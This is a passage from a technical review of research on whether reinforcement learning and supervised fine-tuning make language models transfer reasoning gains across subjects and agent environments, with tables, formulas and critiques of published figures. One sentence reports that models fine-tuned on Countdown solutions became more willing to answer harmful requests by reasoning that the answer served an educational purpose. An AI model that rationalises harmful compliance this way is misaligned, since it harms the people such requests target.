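Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of steps of type $i$ in the two subjects. If planning makes up 20% of the steps in one subject and 10% in the other, it adds 0.1 × ln 2 ≈ 0.07 to the total. The total is zero when the shares are the same in both subjects. It was 0.18 between mathematics and programming, 0.29 between mathematics and the knowledge benchmarks, and 0.69 between programming and the knowledge benchmarks.

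These numbers fit the main pattern but not the rest of the paper's findings. The average divergence between two knowledge benchmarks is 0.19, about the same as between mathematics and programming, yet training on knowledge questions did not help with the knowledge benchmarks. The measure is also symmetric, so it cannot explain why knowledge training slightly improved mathematics while mathematics training did not improve the knowledge benchmarks overall. Finally, it counts types of steps but does not measure their content, so a model can plan, execute and check in the right proportions without knowing what a contract term means.

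### Twelve gains out of twelve

Huan and colleagues used a much larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, which had been through pretraining only. Their RL run used about 47,000 mathematics problems and lasted 140 steps, with 16 answers per problem. The SFT copy in the table imitated solutions to the same problems by Qwen3-32B in its "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Scores are in per cent:

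| Benchmark | Before training | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
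| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

RL on mathematics raised all 12 scores. SFT did almost as well on the AIME and science, but did worse on programming and badly on the last four benchmarks, which Huan and colleagues classify as non-reasoning tasks.

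But on some of those four, the score depends strongly on the style of the answer. Huan and colleagues also tested the finished Qwen3-14B, which can either answer directly or think first. It scored 44.1% on CoQA when it answered directly and 2.6% when it thought first. On HaluEval, the two scores were 70.7% and 5.5%. The same parameters produced both results, so a low score on either benchmark does not show that a model has lost the underlying knowledge.

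This weakens the case against SFT, since a copy trained on thinking-mode solutions picks up a style that lowers its scores on these benchmarks. But style isn't the whole explanation, because a second SFT copy, trained on solutions from the teacher's direct mode, also fell to 41.4% on IFEval and 3.3% on HaluEval. Too little training is another possible cause. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports that performance in other subjects can fall early in SFT, then recover and improve with more training, so a short run can make SFT look worse than it is. Huan and colleagues trained their SFT copies for one and a half passes through the data.

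### The index without its largest term

Huan and colleagues summarise these results with the Transferability Index, the ratio of relative gains outside mathematics to those within it. The RL copy's relative gain in mathematics averages 176%. On the four non-reasoning benchmarks, its relative gains are 182% for CoQA, 9% for MC-TACO, 1% for IFEval and 14% for HaluEval. These average 51.6%, which gives the published index of 29.3%.

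Nearly all of the gain comes from CoQA. Without it, the average relative gain is 8.2% and the index is 4.6%. A 14-billion-parameter model that correctly answers only 10% of simple questions about a passage it is given probably has trouble with the answer format, so much of its rise to 28.2% after RL may reflect shorter or more direct answers. The other three scores rose by 0.8 to 6.3 points, so RL did not hurt performance on these tasks, but there is little sign of a large benefit.

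For the other reasoning tasks, some summary figures in the 2025 version do not match the scores beside them. The RL copy's four scores average 51.0, not the printed 60.0, and its index should be 83.9%, not 79.6%. The SFT copy's index should be 85.7%, but the printed value is 68.6, which is also that copy's ACPBench score, so someone may have copied the wrong number.

SFT is slightly ahead of RL in the corrected figures, but ACPBench distorts both results because its starting score is very low. Without ACPBench, the index is 15% for RL and about zero for SFT. RL therefore still has an advantage on these tasks after the correction, and most of it comes from programming.

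Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 published models and found that RL-trained ones usually kept their general abilities better than SFT-trained ones. However, all the RL models in their comparison of methods began as raw pretrained models, whereas seven of the nine SFT models began as instruction-tuned ones, whose scores could fall further because they started higher. For example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 47.4% on IFEval in its raw version and 80.0% in its instruction-tuned version before any reasoning training.

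RL did not always protect these abilities either. DAPO-Qwen-32B, trained by RL on mathematics, fell from 83.8% to 59.8% on IFEval and from 52.1% to 25.5% on HaluEval. Science scores did not always improve. Two smaller models from the SimpleRL project, also trained by RL on mathematics, improved in programming but lost 8 and 10 points on GPQA-Diamond.

In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, Huan and colleagues put less emphasis on RL itself. They identify learning from the model's own outputs as the main cause of transfer, whether the training signal comes from RL or supervised learning.

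### Where the two papers really differ

The models in the two main experiments started at very different levels. On MATH-500, Huan and colleagues' model rose from 60.4% to 87.8%, while Hu and colleagues' rose from 84.2% to 87.1%. Hu and colleagues' model had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so its starting scores included any benefit of that skill in science or programming. This left RL on mathematics much less to add, both in mathematics and in other subjects.

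Size may also matter, because a model with 14 billion parameters has learned more science and medicine in pretraining than one with 1.5 billion, so it has more knowledge to apply when its reasoning improves. Neither experiment varies the starting point and the size separately, so we cannot tell which matters more.

The two groups also used different tests. Apart from the doubtful jump on CoQA, Huan and colleagues found their largest gains outside mathematics in planning, science and programming, where many problems have exact intermediate steps, and they tested neither law nor finance. The two groups' tests are most alike in healthcare, where both found only small changes. One group measured a gain of 2.6 points on HeadQA, and the other measured a loss of 2.8 points on MedQA and a gain of 2.0 on PubMedQA. Both groups also agree that training on mathematics tends to help with programming.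 They disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, and much of the disagreement is about how far to generalize from the tests each group chose.

### Up to 72 billion parameters

If Hu and colleagues found weak transfer mainly because their models were small, larger models should transfer better. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They ran each configuration three times.

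In mathematics, the results were regular enough to predict. Tan and colleagues fitted the error rate $L$ to a power law:

$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log X + E(N)$$

$X$ is the amount of computation or data, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $E(N)$ sets the starting level. The learning efficiency $k(N)$ increases with model size but levels off above about 32 billion parameters. A curve fitted to models with up to 32 billion parameters closely predicted the results of the 72-billion-parameter model. Scores on mathematics benchmarks from outside the training set also rose steadily.

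In other subjects, the models improved only slightly on HumanEval and on SuperGPQA, a set of science questions. The larger models got worse at zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house. So using a large or raw model does not guarantee broad transfer.

This is hard to reconcile with some of Huan and colleagues' figures. DAPO-Qwen-32B started from Qwen2.5-32B, which belongs to the series Tan and colleagues trained, and its score rose from 33.8% to 52.5% on GPQA-Diamond and from 28.6% to 52.6% on LiveCodeBench. The difference may come partly from the amount of training and partly from the benchmarks, since HumanEval's programming tasks are fairly easy and leave a large model less room to improve. Tan and colleagues also wrote a separate prompt for each subject, and in the mathematics prompt they asked the model to think step by step. Good prompts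 can raise the starting model's scores and so reduce the measured gain from RL.

### When the training subject hardly matters

Experiments that vary the training subject suggest another interpretation of Huan and colleagues' result. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base by RL on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by about 20 points with each subject, most with mathematics and least with puzzles. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), RL on chat prompts, with a reward model scoring the responses, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as RL on mathematics problems did.

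Puzzles and chat prompts teach little algebra, so most of a raw model's gain in mathematics must come from something that many kinds of RL provide, such as working through a problem before answering, finishing within the length limit or stating the result clearly. Likewise, when RL on mathematics raises a raw model's science score by 15 points, RL on a quite different subject might have raised it as much. One could test this directly by training Qwen3-14B-Base with RL on, say, legal questions and measuring the change on GPQA-Diamond.

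Better answer formatting can explain part of such a gain, but apparently not all of it. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes RL on finding examples that disprove false mathematical statements. After this training, accuracy rose from 13% to 65% on MATH-500, but only from 83% to 88% on GSM8K, where the starting model already gave its answers in the right format. The two gains are not directly comparable, because a score of 83% leaves less room for improvement, but the 5-point gain is the safer estimate of better reasoning, and the paper uses GSM8K for that purpose. SFT alone produced no gain on GSM8K.

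Some subjects improve little when a model is trained only on others. In *When Domains Interact*, science scores rose somewhat after training on other subjects, though less readily than mathematics scores did. Logic and puzzle scores hardly rose unless the training included those subjects, which fits Tan and colleagues' finding that mathematics training did not improve performance on zebra puzzles. The reason may be that Qwen models were pretrained on so much mathematics that almost any RL brings out their mathematical ability, but on far fewer logic puzzles.

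If a subject needs its own training data, one remedy is to train on a mix of subjects. Hu and colleagues tried this with about 13,300 problems from each of their three fields, keeping the total at 40,000. The mixed model scored 1.9 points higher than the starting model in programming, but 3.6 lower in mathematics and 2.2 lower on the knowledge benchmarks. They report that it improved on the single-subject models by 2.7 points overall, but their table compares it with the lowest single-subject result in each field. They drew the mixture at random and regard the result as a lower bound on what a better-chosen one could achieve.

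## What reinforcement learning changes in a model

Training a model with RL on puzzles improves its algebra, but RL on algebra barely improves its puzzle solving. Explaining this pattern requires knowing what the training changes in the model. The usual answer, that RL generalizes while SFT memorizes, is ambiguous because people use "RL generalizes" for three different claims: that RL preserves a model's other abilities, makes it more reliable at things it could already do some of the time, or gives it new abilities. If a model's law score stays at 60% while its mathematics improves, it has kept an old ability, but nothing has transferred to law. If the law score rises to 70%, the model may have gained a new skill or may only be making better use of what it already knew.

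### What happens to old abilities

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, gave the slogan its wording. They trained a Llama model with 11 billion parameters, which accepts images as well as text, on two tasks and then changed a rule. In a card game, the model has to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed directions through city streets, and it had to answer with compass directions in training ("northeast") and with relative ones in the test ("slightly left"). After a first round of SFT, one copy continued with RL and another with more SFT, using equal computation. The table gives success under the changed rule in per cent, counted per game for the cards and per step for the navigation:

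| Test under the changed rule | Starting point | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

In all four rows, the SFT copy's decline accounts for most of the gap between the copies, and the RL copy's gain accounts for less. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is too steep to be explained by a loss of spatial skill. The SFT copy had probably learned to answer in compass directions whatever the instructions asked for, and so could no longer adapt when they changed.

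RL itself produced more transfer when the images changed but the rules stayed the same. After training on black cards, the RL-trained copy's success rate on red cards rose from 23.6% to 41.2%, while the SFT-trained copy's fell to 13.7%. In navigation of unfamiliar cities, RL raised the success rate from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%.

These results depended on the set-up. RL failed on the raw model because the model's rambling answers earned no usable reward, and it could not repair a copy that had already had too much SFT. The model could revise its answer after feedback from a checking program, and RL's gain under the changed card rule was 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking but only 0.5 with one.

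*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of the SFT failure to the fixed wording of the training instructions. If every training example states the same rule in the same words, the model can ignore the rule and still answer correctly. Varying the instructions removed this shortcut. When the examples also included written-out reasoning, SFT matched or surpassed RL on the paper's tests, which included harder card games and larger versions of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

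A changed card rule is still close to the training task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested abilities unrelated to what the models were trained on. They trained a 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a robot model to pick up a can in simulation. For each task they trained dozens of versions with different settings, to compare RL and SFT models that were equally good at the new task. They tested the language models on six older benchmarks, including general knowledge, common sense and programming. RL barely changed these scores, but SFT lowered them, most severely in the mathematics experiment, where even a small gain on the new task came with a sharp drop in benchmark scores.

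After RL on mathematics, the model's scores on older benchmarks stayed roughly level. This is good evidence that the model kept its existing abilities but poor evidence of transfer, because a broad improvement should have raised those scores.

### Why learning from its own answers keeps a model close to its starting point

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets. The best one was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model before and after training, measured on the new task. For two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over possible answers $y$,

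$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

which is zero if the two are identical and grows as they come apart.

Most of the evidence comes from a toy network small enough to train many times. The network is given a picture of a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 6. It had already learned to classify pictures of clothing, and the loss of that skill measured its forgetting. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, for RL and SFT alike, while changes in the network's parameters or internal activations explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

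RL tends to find solutions with a low KL divergence from the original model because it learns from answers the model already gives. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 30% of the time, with a diagram 9% of the time and by an unusual substitution 1% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 60%. A reward for correct answers is the same for all three methods. The middle column of this table shows the result if training removed the wrong answers and kept the right ones in the same proportions. The right-hand column shows the model after SFT has taught it to copy a teacher that always uses the substitution.

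| | Before training | Wrong answers removed | Teacher's method copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 30% | 75% | 0% |
| Diagram | 9% | 22.5% | 0% |
| Substitution | 1% | 2.5% | 100% |
| Wrong answers | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 0 | 0.92 | 4.61 |

Both trained models are always right, but the second has moved much further from the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the distribution in the middle column is the closest to the starting model of all those that give only correct answers, and that, under simplifying conditions, RL converges to the closest solution the model can represent. The proofs use the divergence of the new model from the old one, but the divergence in the opposite direction was the best predictor of forgetting. The mismatch is probably harmless, because the two predicted forgetting almost equally well in the toy network (93%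 and 96%).

Unlike SFT, RL also trains on wrong answers, and this could have been why it causes less forgetting. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues tried a version of RL that ignores wrong answers, and it preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. An offline method that used another model's wrong answers as negative examples caused about as much forgetting as SFT. So the reduced forgetting came from training the model on its own current output.

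*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and adds a remedy that takes less compute, which is to have the model generate new examples at the start of each pass through the data and then apply SFT to them. But SFT on examples that came only from the starting model caused severe forgetting. The theory doesn't easily explain this result, since the middle column of the table covers the starting model's own correct answers. SFT may cause forgetting here because it repeats a limited number of these answers, so the model learns the particular texts rather than the distribution they came from.

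In the toy network, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate the closest correct distribution directly. SFT on examples from that distribution caused even less forgetting than RL, and SFT on the answers of an RL-trained model matched RL. The advantage therefore seems to come from the answers a model learns from, and RL is a convenient way to get suitable ones.

### How far the models drift

Huan and colleagues measured how far their 14-billion-parameter models, whose benchmark results appear above, drifted from the starting model. On prompts from MATH-500, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.084 after RL and 0.372 after SFT on a teacher's direct answers. On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, it was 0.019 after RL and 0.283 after SFT, a fifteenfold difference. This is consistent with the IFEval scores, which barely changed after RL but fell 28 points after this SFT.

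They also let each trained model write a response and checked how highly the starting model would have ranked each token. The average shift in rank was about 1 for RL and 10.6 for the same SFT copy. When they asked for a resignation email, only 14 tokens changed rank in the RL model's response, compared with 158 in the response of the copy trained on "thinking" solutions. The 158 included many words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that belong in a worked solution. These raw counts exaggerate the contrast, because a model that thinks at length writes more tokens that can shift.

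A third measure is harder to interpret. Huan and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce the models' internal activations to the two directions in which they vary most, then calculated how far the average position moved in training. On non-reasoning tasks, it moved by nearly the same amount after RL (36.9 units) as after SFT on thinking solutions (38.2), although the RL model scored 40.7% on HaluEval and the SFT model 2.3%. It moved furthest, by 129.8 units, in the finished Qwen3-14B in its direct mode, which does well on HaluEval. The size of a PCA shift therefore doesn't show whether training has damaged a model. Shenfeld and colleagues similarly found that activation changes predict forgetting only weakly.

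### Can better data close the gap?

If SFT causes forgetting because of the answers used for training, better answers should prevent it. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. RL raised the model's average score on 12 benchmarks outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse than RL on these benchmarks, whether the solutions came from a stronger model or from the RL-trained model, though the RL-trained model's solutions gave better results than the stronger model's.

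Hou and colleagues then pointed out that RL had used eight answers per problem rather than one. When they gave SFT as many correct answers as RL had produced, about 39,000, most of the gap closed. When they also added about 98,000 wrong answers, to match the total number RL had produced, SFT performed as well as RL. Many wrong answers contain sound steps before the error, which may explain why they help. SFT did better than RL with the best mixture, which took 90% of its answers from the RL-trained model and 10% from the stronger model.

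The larger datasets may help because they contain rarer methods of solving a problem. A language model identified 138 methods in the solutions, and the larger datasets covered more of the rare ones. Models trained on those datasets also used the rare methods more often on questions outside mathematics.

This does not make RL redundant, because most of the winning data came from a model that had already been through RL. Some of the gap also seems to come from answer format. On MMLU-Pro, whose multiple-choice questions have up to ten options, the starting model scored 9.2%, the RL model 45.7% and the SFT model trained on the stronger model's solutions 1.1%. Guessing would score about 10%, so the 1.1% probably means the scoring program could not find most of the answers. The rise on this benchmark alone accounts for about 3 of RL's 10 points.

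The length of training also affects transfer. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* trained Qwen3-14B-Base, the model that Huan and colleagues used, on 20,480 worked mathematics solutions. After one pass, transfer was weak, as Huan and colleagues had found. After eight passes, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science, from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming and from 64.2% to 68.9% on instruction following. These gains are larger than those from Huan and colleagues' RL run, though the solutions came from a stronger model and the two groups' test set-ups differ.

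The same paper also trained the model on solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game similar to the card game above. Its accuracy still rose by 9 points on science and 6 on programming. Countdown contains no science, so the model must have learned something more general from the solutions, perhaps to check its work and go back after a mistake. Weaker models copied the length of the solutions without much benefit. The trained models also became more willing to answer harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the answer would serve an educational purpose.

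More passes of SFT do not always help. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained over 100 models, mostly with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, on DNA, RNA and protein tasks. They held out whole molecular networks, a disease and two species for testing. On the DNA task, the smaller model's accuracy on familiar networks rose from about 68% after one pass to 90% after 16. On unfamiliar networks, it peaked at about 73% after two to four passes and fell to 68% after 32. These models were smaller and were trained repeatedly on about 1,000 examples, which could explain why they over-specialized sooner. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* also found broad losses after 16 passes at a high, constant learning rate.

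Fesser and colleagues then applied RL to their best SFT models. Accuracy on unfamiliar DNA networks rose by about 5 points, and the score on unfamiliar species rose by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the improvement came in the first few passes. For a fixed budget, they recommend brief SFT followed by a larger amount of RL.

The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that poor SFT generalization may come from unfavourable training conditions rather than an inherent limit. That seems right, but the conditions still matter to developers, because RL stays close to the starting model by default, whereas SFT needs many suitable answers, varied instructions and the right number of passes over the data to generalize well.

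### Making likely answers likelier

Staying close to the starting model also limits what RL can add. In the common form of RL that includes a KL penalty, training seeks the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

for each training question $x$. Here $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the model before RL, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y \mid x)$ to zero, while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1, gives the optimum:

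$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The divisor $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the ideal result of training is the old distribution with the rewarded answers scaled up. Scaling leaves an answer with zero probability at zero.

Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, work out what this means for accuracy. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference model is right with probability $Q$, then the optimal policy is right with probability

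$$\frac{aQ}{1 - Q + aQ}, \qquad a = e^{1/\beta}$$

In other words, RL multiplies the odds of a right answer by $a$. With $\beta = 0.2$, the factor is about 148:

| Accuracy before RL | Accuracy at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001% | 0.015% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% |
| 5% | 88.7% |
| 50% | 99.3% |

A language model almost never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, but the probability of a complete solution can be close to zero. If a solution requires 20 correct choices and the model gets each one right with probability one half, it succeeds about once in a million attempts.

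Ni and colleagues call GRPO a conservative reweighting of the starting model. To test this, they trained small transformers from scratch on string puzzles, so that they knew everything the models had seen. For example, the models learned to apply a fixed letter substitution once or twice in a row and were tested on applying it three times. GRPO improved performance on unfamiliar puzzles only if pretraining had included enough puzzles of that kind. Each model had only 1,000 examples for GRPO, so the experiment provides little evidence about long training.

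The formula is less restrictive than it looks because it assumes that the reference model stays fixed. If developers replace the reference with the newly trained model and train again, each round multiplies the odds by another 148. An accuracy of 0.0001% would become about 2% after two rounds and 77% after three. The obstacle is finding the first correct answer, which would take about a million attempts.

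The formula also treats every question separately and contains no term for questions outside the training set. If a model stored its behaviour for each question in a separate place, RL on mathematics would not change its answers to legal questions. Transfer, good or bad, occurs because the model uses the same parameters for all questions, which the formula does not describe. The formula can indicate how far accuracy might rise on a training question, but for a test question it is at best an analogy.

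### One attempt or sixty-four

If RL only reweights answers, it should raise the chance of success in one attempt more than the chance of at least one success in many. Researchers test this with pass@k. Take two problems that a model solves 5% of the time each. After RL, it solves one of them 50% of the time and the other never. The averages over the two problems are:

| Attempts (k) | Average pass@k before RL | Average pass@k after RL |
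|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25% |
| 8 | 34% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 64 | 96% | 50% |

Suppose a model solves each of two problems on 5% of attempts before training, and afterwards solves the first on 50% of attempts and the second on none. Its average accuracy has risen fivefold, but it can solve fewer problems. Before training, the chance of failing all 64 attempts at either problem was 0.95 to the 64th power, or less than 4%. After training, the model will almost certainly solve the first problem within 64 attempts but will never solve the second. This can happen because the parameters that favour a method for the first problem may suppress the method that the second one needs.

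*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that the range of problems a model can solve often narrows during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and that the reasoning in RL-trained models' answers already lies within what the starting model produces. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, could add new patterns of reasoning. These results reverse the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", because distillation, a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), extends a model's abilities, while RL makes better use of the ones it already has.

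Pass@k can overstate a model's ability. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing is almost certain to succeed at least once in 64 attempts, so a high pass@64 would not be evidence of ability. Even on a problem with a numerical answer, a model may reach the right number through faulty reasoning. The measure is most convincing for tasks where a lucky guess is unlikely, such as programming with thorough tests.

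Its practical importance also depends on whether the user can recognise the right answer. A programmer with a good set of tests can generate 64 programs and keep one that passes. Someone who asks for legal advice usually gets one answer and can't tell whether another would have been better. For that person, the rise from 5% to 25% is a real improvement, even if the model learned nothing new.

### Rewards that carry no information

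In 2025, Shao and colleagues obtained large gains in mathematics from GRPO with spurious rewards. Ni and colleagues cite this result as a reason to doubt that the reward teaches the model to reason. In the extreme case, a coin toss decides each answer's reward, so right and wrong answers alike have an average advantage of zero and the reward favours neither. If accuracy still rises, another part of the procedure, such as the clipping of updates, must be reinforcing habits the model already had, and those habits must happen to help with mathematics.

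The effect seems to depend on the model and the test. Wu and colleagues' random rewards raised Qwen's MATH-500 score but gave no steady improvement on newly generated arithmetic. Ni and colleagues found that the gains from ordinary GRPO also vary by model and dataset. GRPO improved Qwen2.5-7B by 31.2% on MATH-500 and 5.2% on PharmDB, a medical dataset, but improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 1.4% and 16.7%, respectively. Each model gained most where its earlier training had presumably prepared it best. An experiment with one Qwen model and one mathematics benchmark therefore can't show that RL taught the model anything without a random-reward run for comparison.

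### New combinations of known skills

A model could acquire a new ability just by combining steps it already knows. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, tested this on tasks where a model translates sentences into formal commands, such as "jump twice and turn left" into JUMP JUMP LTURN. The training data contained all the words and the rules for joining them, but not the combinations in the test. Fu and Liu gave a Qwen and a Llama model some SFT, then applied GRPO.

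The largest improvements were on test commands longer than those in training. The Llama model's accuracy on these was 11.9% with SFT alone, 18.5% after RL with a right-or-wrong reward and 23.4% when the reward also gave credit for partly correct commands. Most other gains were between 1 and 4 points. The SFT models' mistakes often repeated combinations that were common in training, and RL made such mistakes less common.

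This is weaker evidence for a new ability than it first appears. Fu and Liu also report that RL mainly improved the first answer, and that the SFT and RL models did about equally well when given many attempts. The SFT models could therefore already produce many of the right combinations, even though these were new relative to the training data, but they were more likely to produce familiar ones.

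Other work makes a stronger claim. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yuan and colleagues showed RL can teach a model combinations of skills that its earlier training had not explicitly taught. It also reports that Zhang and colleagues found that gains beyond the starting model occur only under specific conditions on the task and the training data.

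The sharpening account and the stronger claim could both be right. Suppose a task needs two independent skills, and the model manages each 1% of the time. It then completes the task once in 10,000 attempts, so RL with 16 answers per question would almost never produce a success. If the model first practises each skill separately until it succeeds half the time, it will complete the combined task in about a quarter of attempts, or four out of 16, which is often enough for RL to work. Each stage only makes answers the model could already produce more likely, but the final model has an ability that the starting model practically lacked. Training that moves from easier to harder problems relies on this effect, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can take a model beyond its starting abilities.

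For this to work, the model has to keep assigning probability to several approaches. RRV and colleagues calculate how much one RL update changes the probability of a token at a point where a solution could branch. With learning rate $\eta$ and advantage $A$, the change is about $\eta A \varepsilon^2$ if the model already gives that token a probability of $1 - \varepsilon$, and about $\eta A \frac{1}{N}\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)$ if $N$ tokens are equally likely. The factor multiplying $\eta A$ is 0.0001 when $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 0.19 when four tokens are equally likely. A model that is 99% sure of its next step therefore hardly responds to a reward or penalty there, even if the step is a mistake.

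They therefore had a Llama model with 3 billion parameters write up to 64 different correct solutions to each of about 7,000 school mathematics problems. They prompted it with problem-solving advice from the mathematician George Pólya, such as working backwards or splitting a problem into parts. Compared with RL alone, SFT on these solutions followed by RL raised pass@64 by about 2 to 7 points on six mathematics benchmarks, and also improved performance in programming and in reasoning about stories. So a developer can act before RL begins to reduce the kind of narrowing shown in the two-problem example.

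### Where each account expects transfer

The three claims predict different results on tasks outside the training distribution. Suppose a laboratory trains a model by RL on mathematics and programming and then tries it on these tasks:

| Test task | If RL only preserves abilities | If RL sharpens existing abilities | If RL also builds new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law questions that the model answers correctly 30% of the time | No change | Improvement, if careful step-by-step work helps | Improvement, if careful step-by-step work helps |
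| A task that needs two trained skills together and that the model fails in 1,000 attempts | No change | Little or no change | Possible improvement |
| Questions about a regulation that the model has never seen | No change | No change | No change |

The first row fits the sharpening account best. A raw model has many half-working abilities that better habits can improve. This would explain why Huan and colleagues found broad gains with a raw model, while Hu and colleagues found much smaller gains with a model that already reasoned at length. Sharpening also fits the Llama model's large gain on medical questions after RL on mathematics.

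Preservation alone cannot explain these gains, but it may describe the effect of RL on a model that already has good habits. If so, more RL on mathematics would leave the model's law score roughly unchanged, as Shenfeld and colleagues found for scores on their six older benchmarks.

The second row separates sharpening from the creation of new abilities, and the evidence is thinnest here. A convincing test would use tasks whose answers are too specific to guess, give the starting model hundreds or thousands of attempts at each, and keep only the tasks it never solved. If RL on the component skills then produced regular successes on those tasks, reweighting the model's old answers could not explain them. Fu and Liu's pass@k results suggest that many apparent cases of new combinations would fail this test. The accounts agree on the last row, because a model cannot learn what a regulation says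 by practicing mathematics.

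## Agents in environments they were not trained in

Most of the tests described so far require one answer to one prompt. An agent can fail a task even when it has the necessary knowledge, because it also has to read an unfamiliar display, use unfamiliar commands and recover from its own mistakes. For example, a laboratory might train an agent to enter invoices in one accounting program, and a firm might then use it to close the month's books in another. The new program may follow a different country's tax rules, so the agent needs different background knowledge. It may also return a long web page instead of a short table, and require three clicks instead of a single command. The task is also longer, perhaps 40 actions rather than five.

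The other changes do more harm when tasks are longer. If every action has to be right and the agent gets 98% of them right, it completes 82% of ten-step tasks and 45% of 40-step tasks. If unfamiliar commands lower its accuracy per action to 95%, those figures fall to 60% and 13%. Real agents can undo some of their mistakes, so this calculation overstates the effect, but a small loss of reliability in a new interface can still greatly reduce success on long tasks.

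### Five environments, one at a time

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used GRPO to train instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five text-based environments:

| Environment | Task | Actions | Needs world knowledge | Lists valid actions at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Find and buy a product that fits a description | Search, click | Yes | No |
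| SearchQA | Answer questions with the help of a search engine | Search, answer | Yes | No |
| TextCraft | Craft items from the game Minecraft | Get, craft, check inventory | No | No |
| ALFWorld | Do household jobs such as heating food | 13 kinds, including open, heat and slice | No | No |
| BabyAI | Move through a grid and handle objects | 10 kinds, including turn, pick up and drop | No | Yes |

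The first experiments measured transfer from easy to hard tasks in the same environment, with difficulty based on how often the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded before training. Training on easy WebShop tasks raised that model's score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, while training on the hard tasks themselves raised it to 81.4. Across the five environments, the average gain on hard tasks was 40 points after easy training and 45 after hard training. An agent apparently learns much of what it needs from any task in an environment, such as which commands work and where to look for information. After training on easy BabyAI tasks, the smaller model also wasted less effort, averaging 4.2 turns per task, down from 10.8.

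Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones. In their results, this order gave the highest overall score in five of the ten combinations of model and environment, so it is only a reasonable default.

Transfer to other environments was far weaker. The table gives the larger model's scores, averaged over eight attempts per task:

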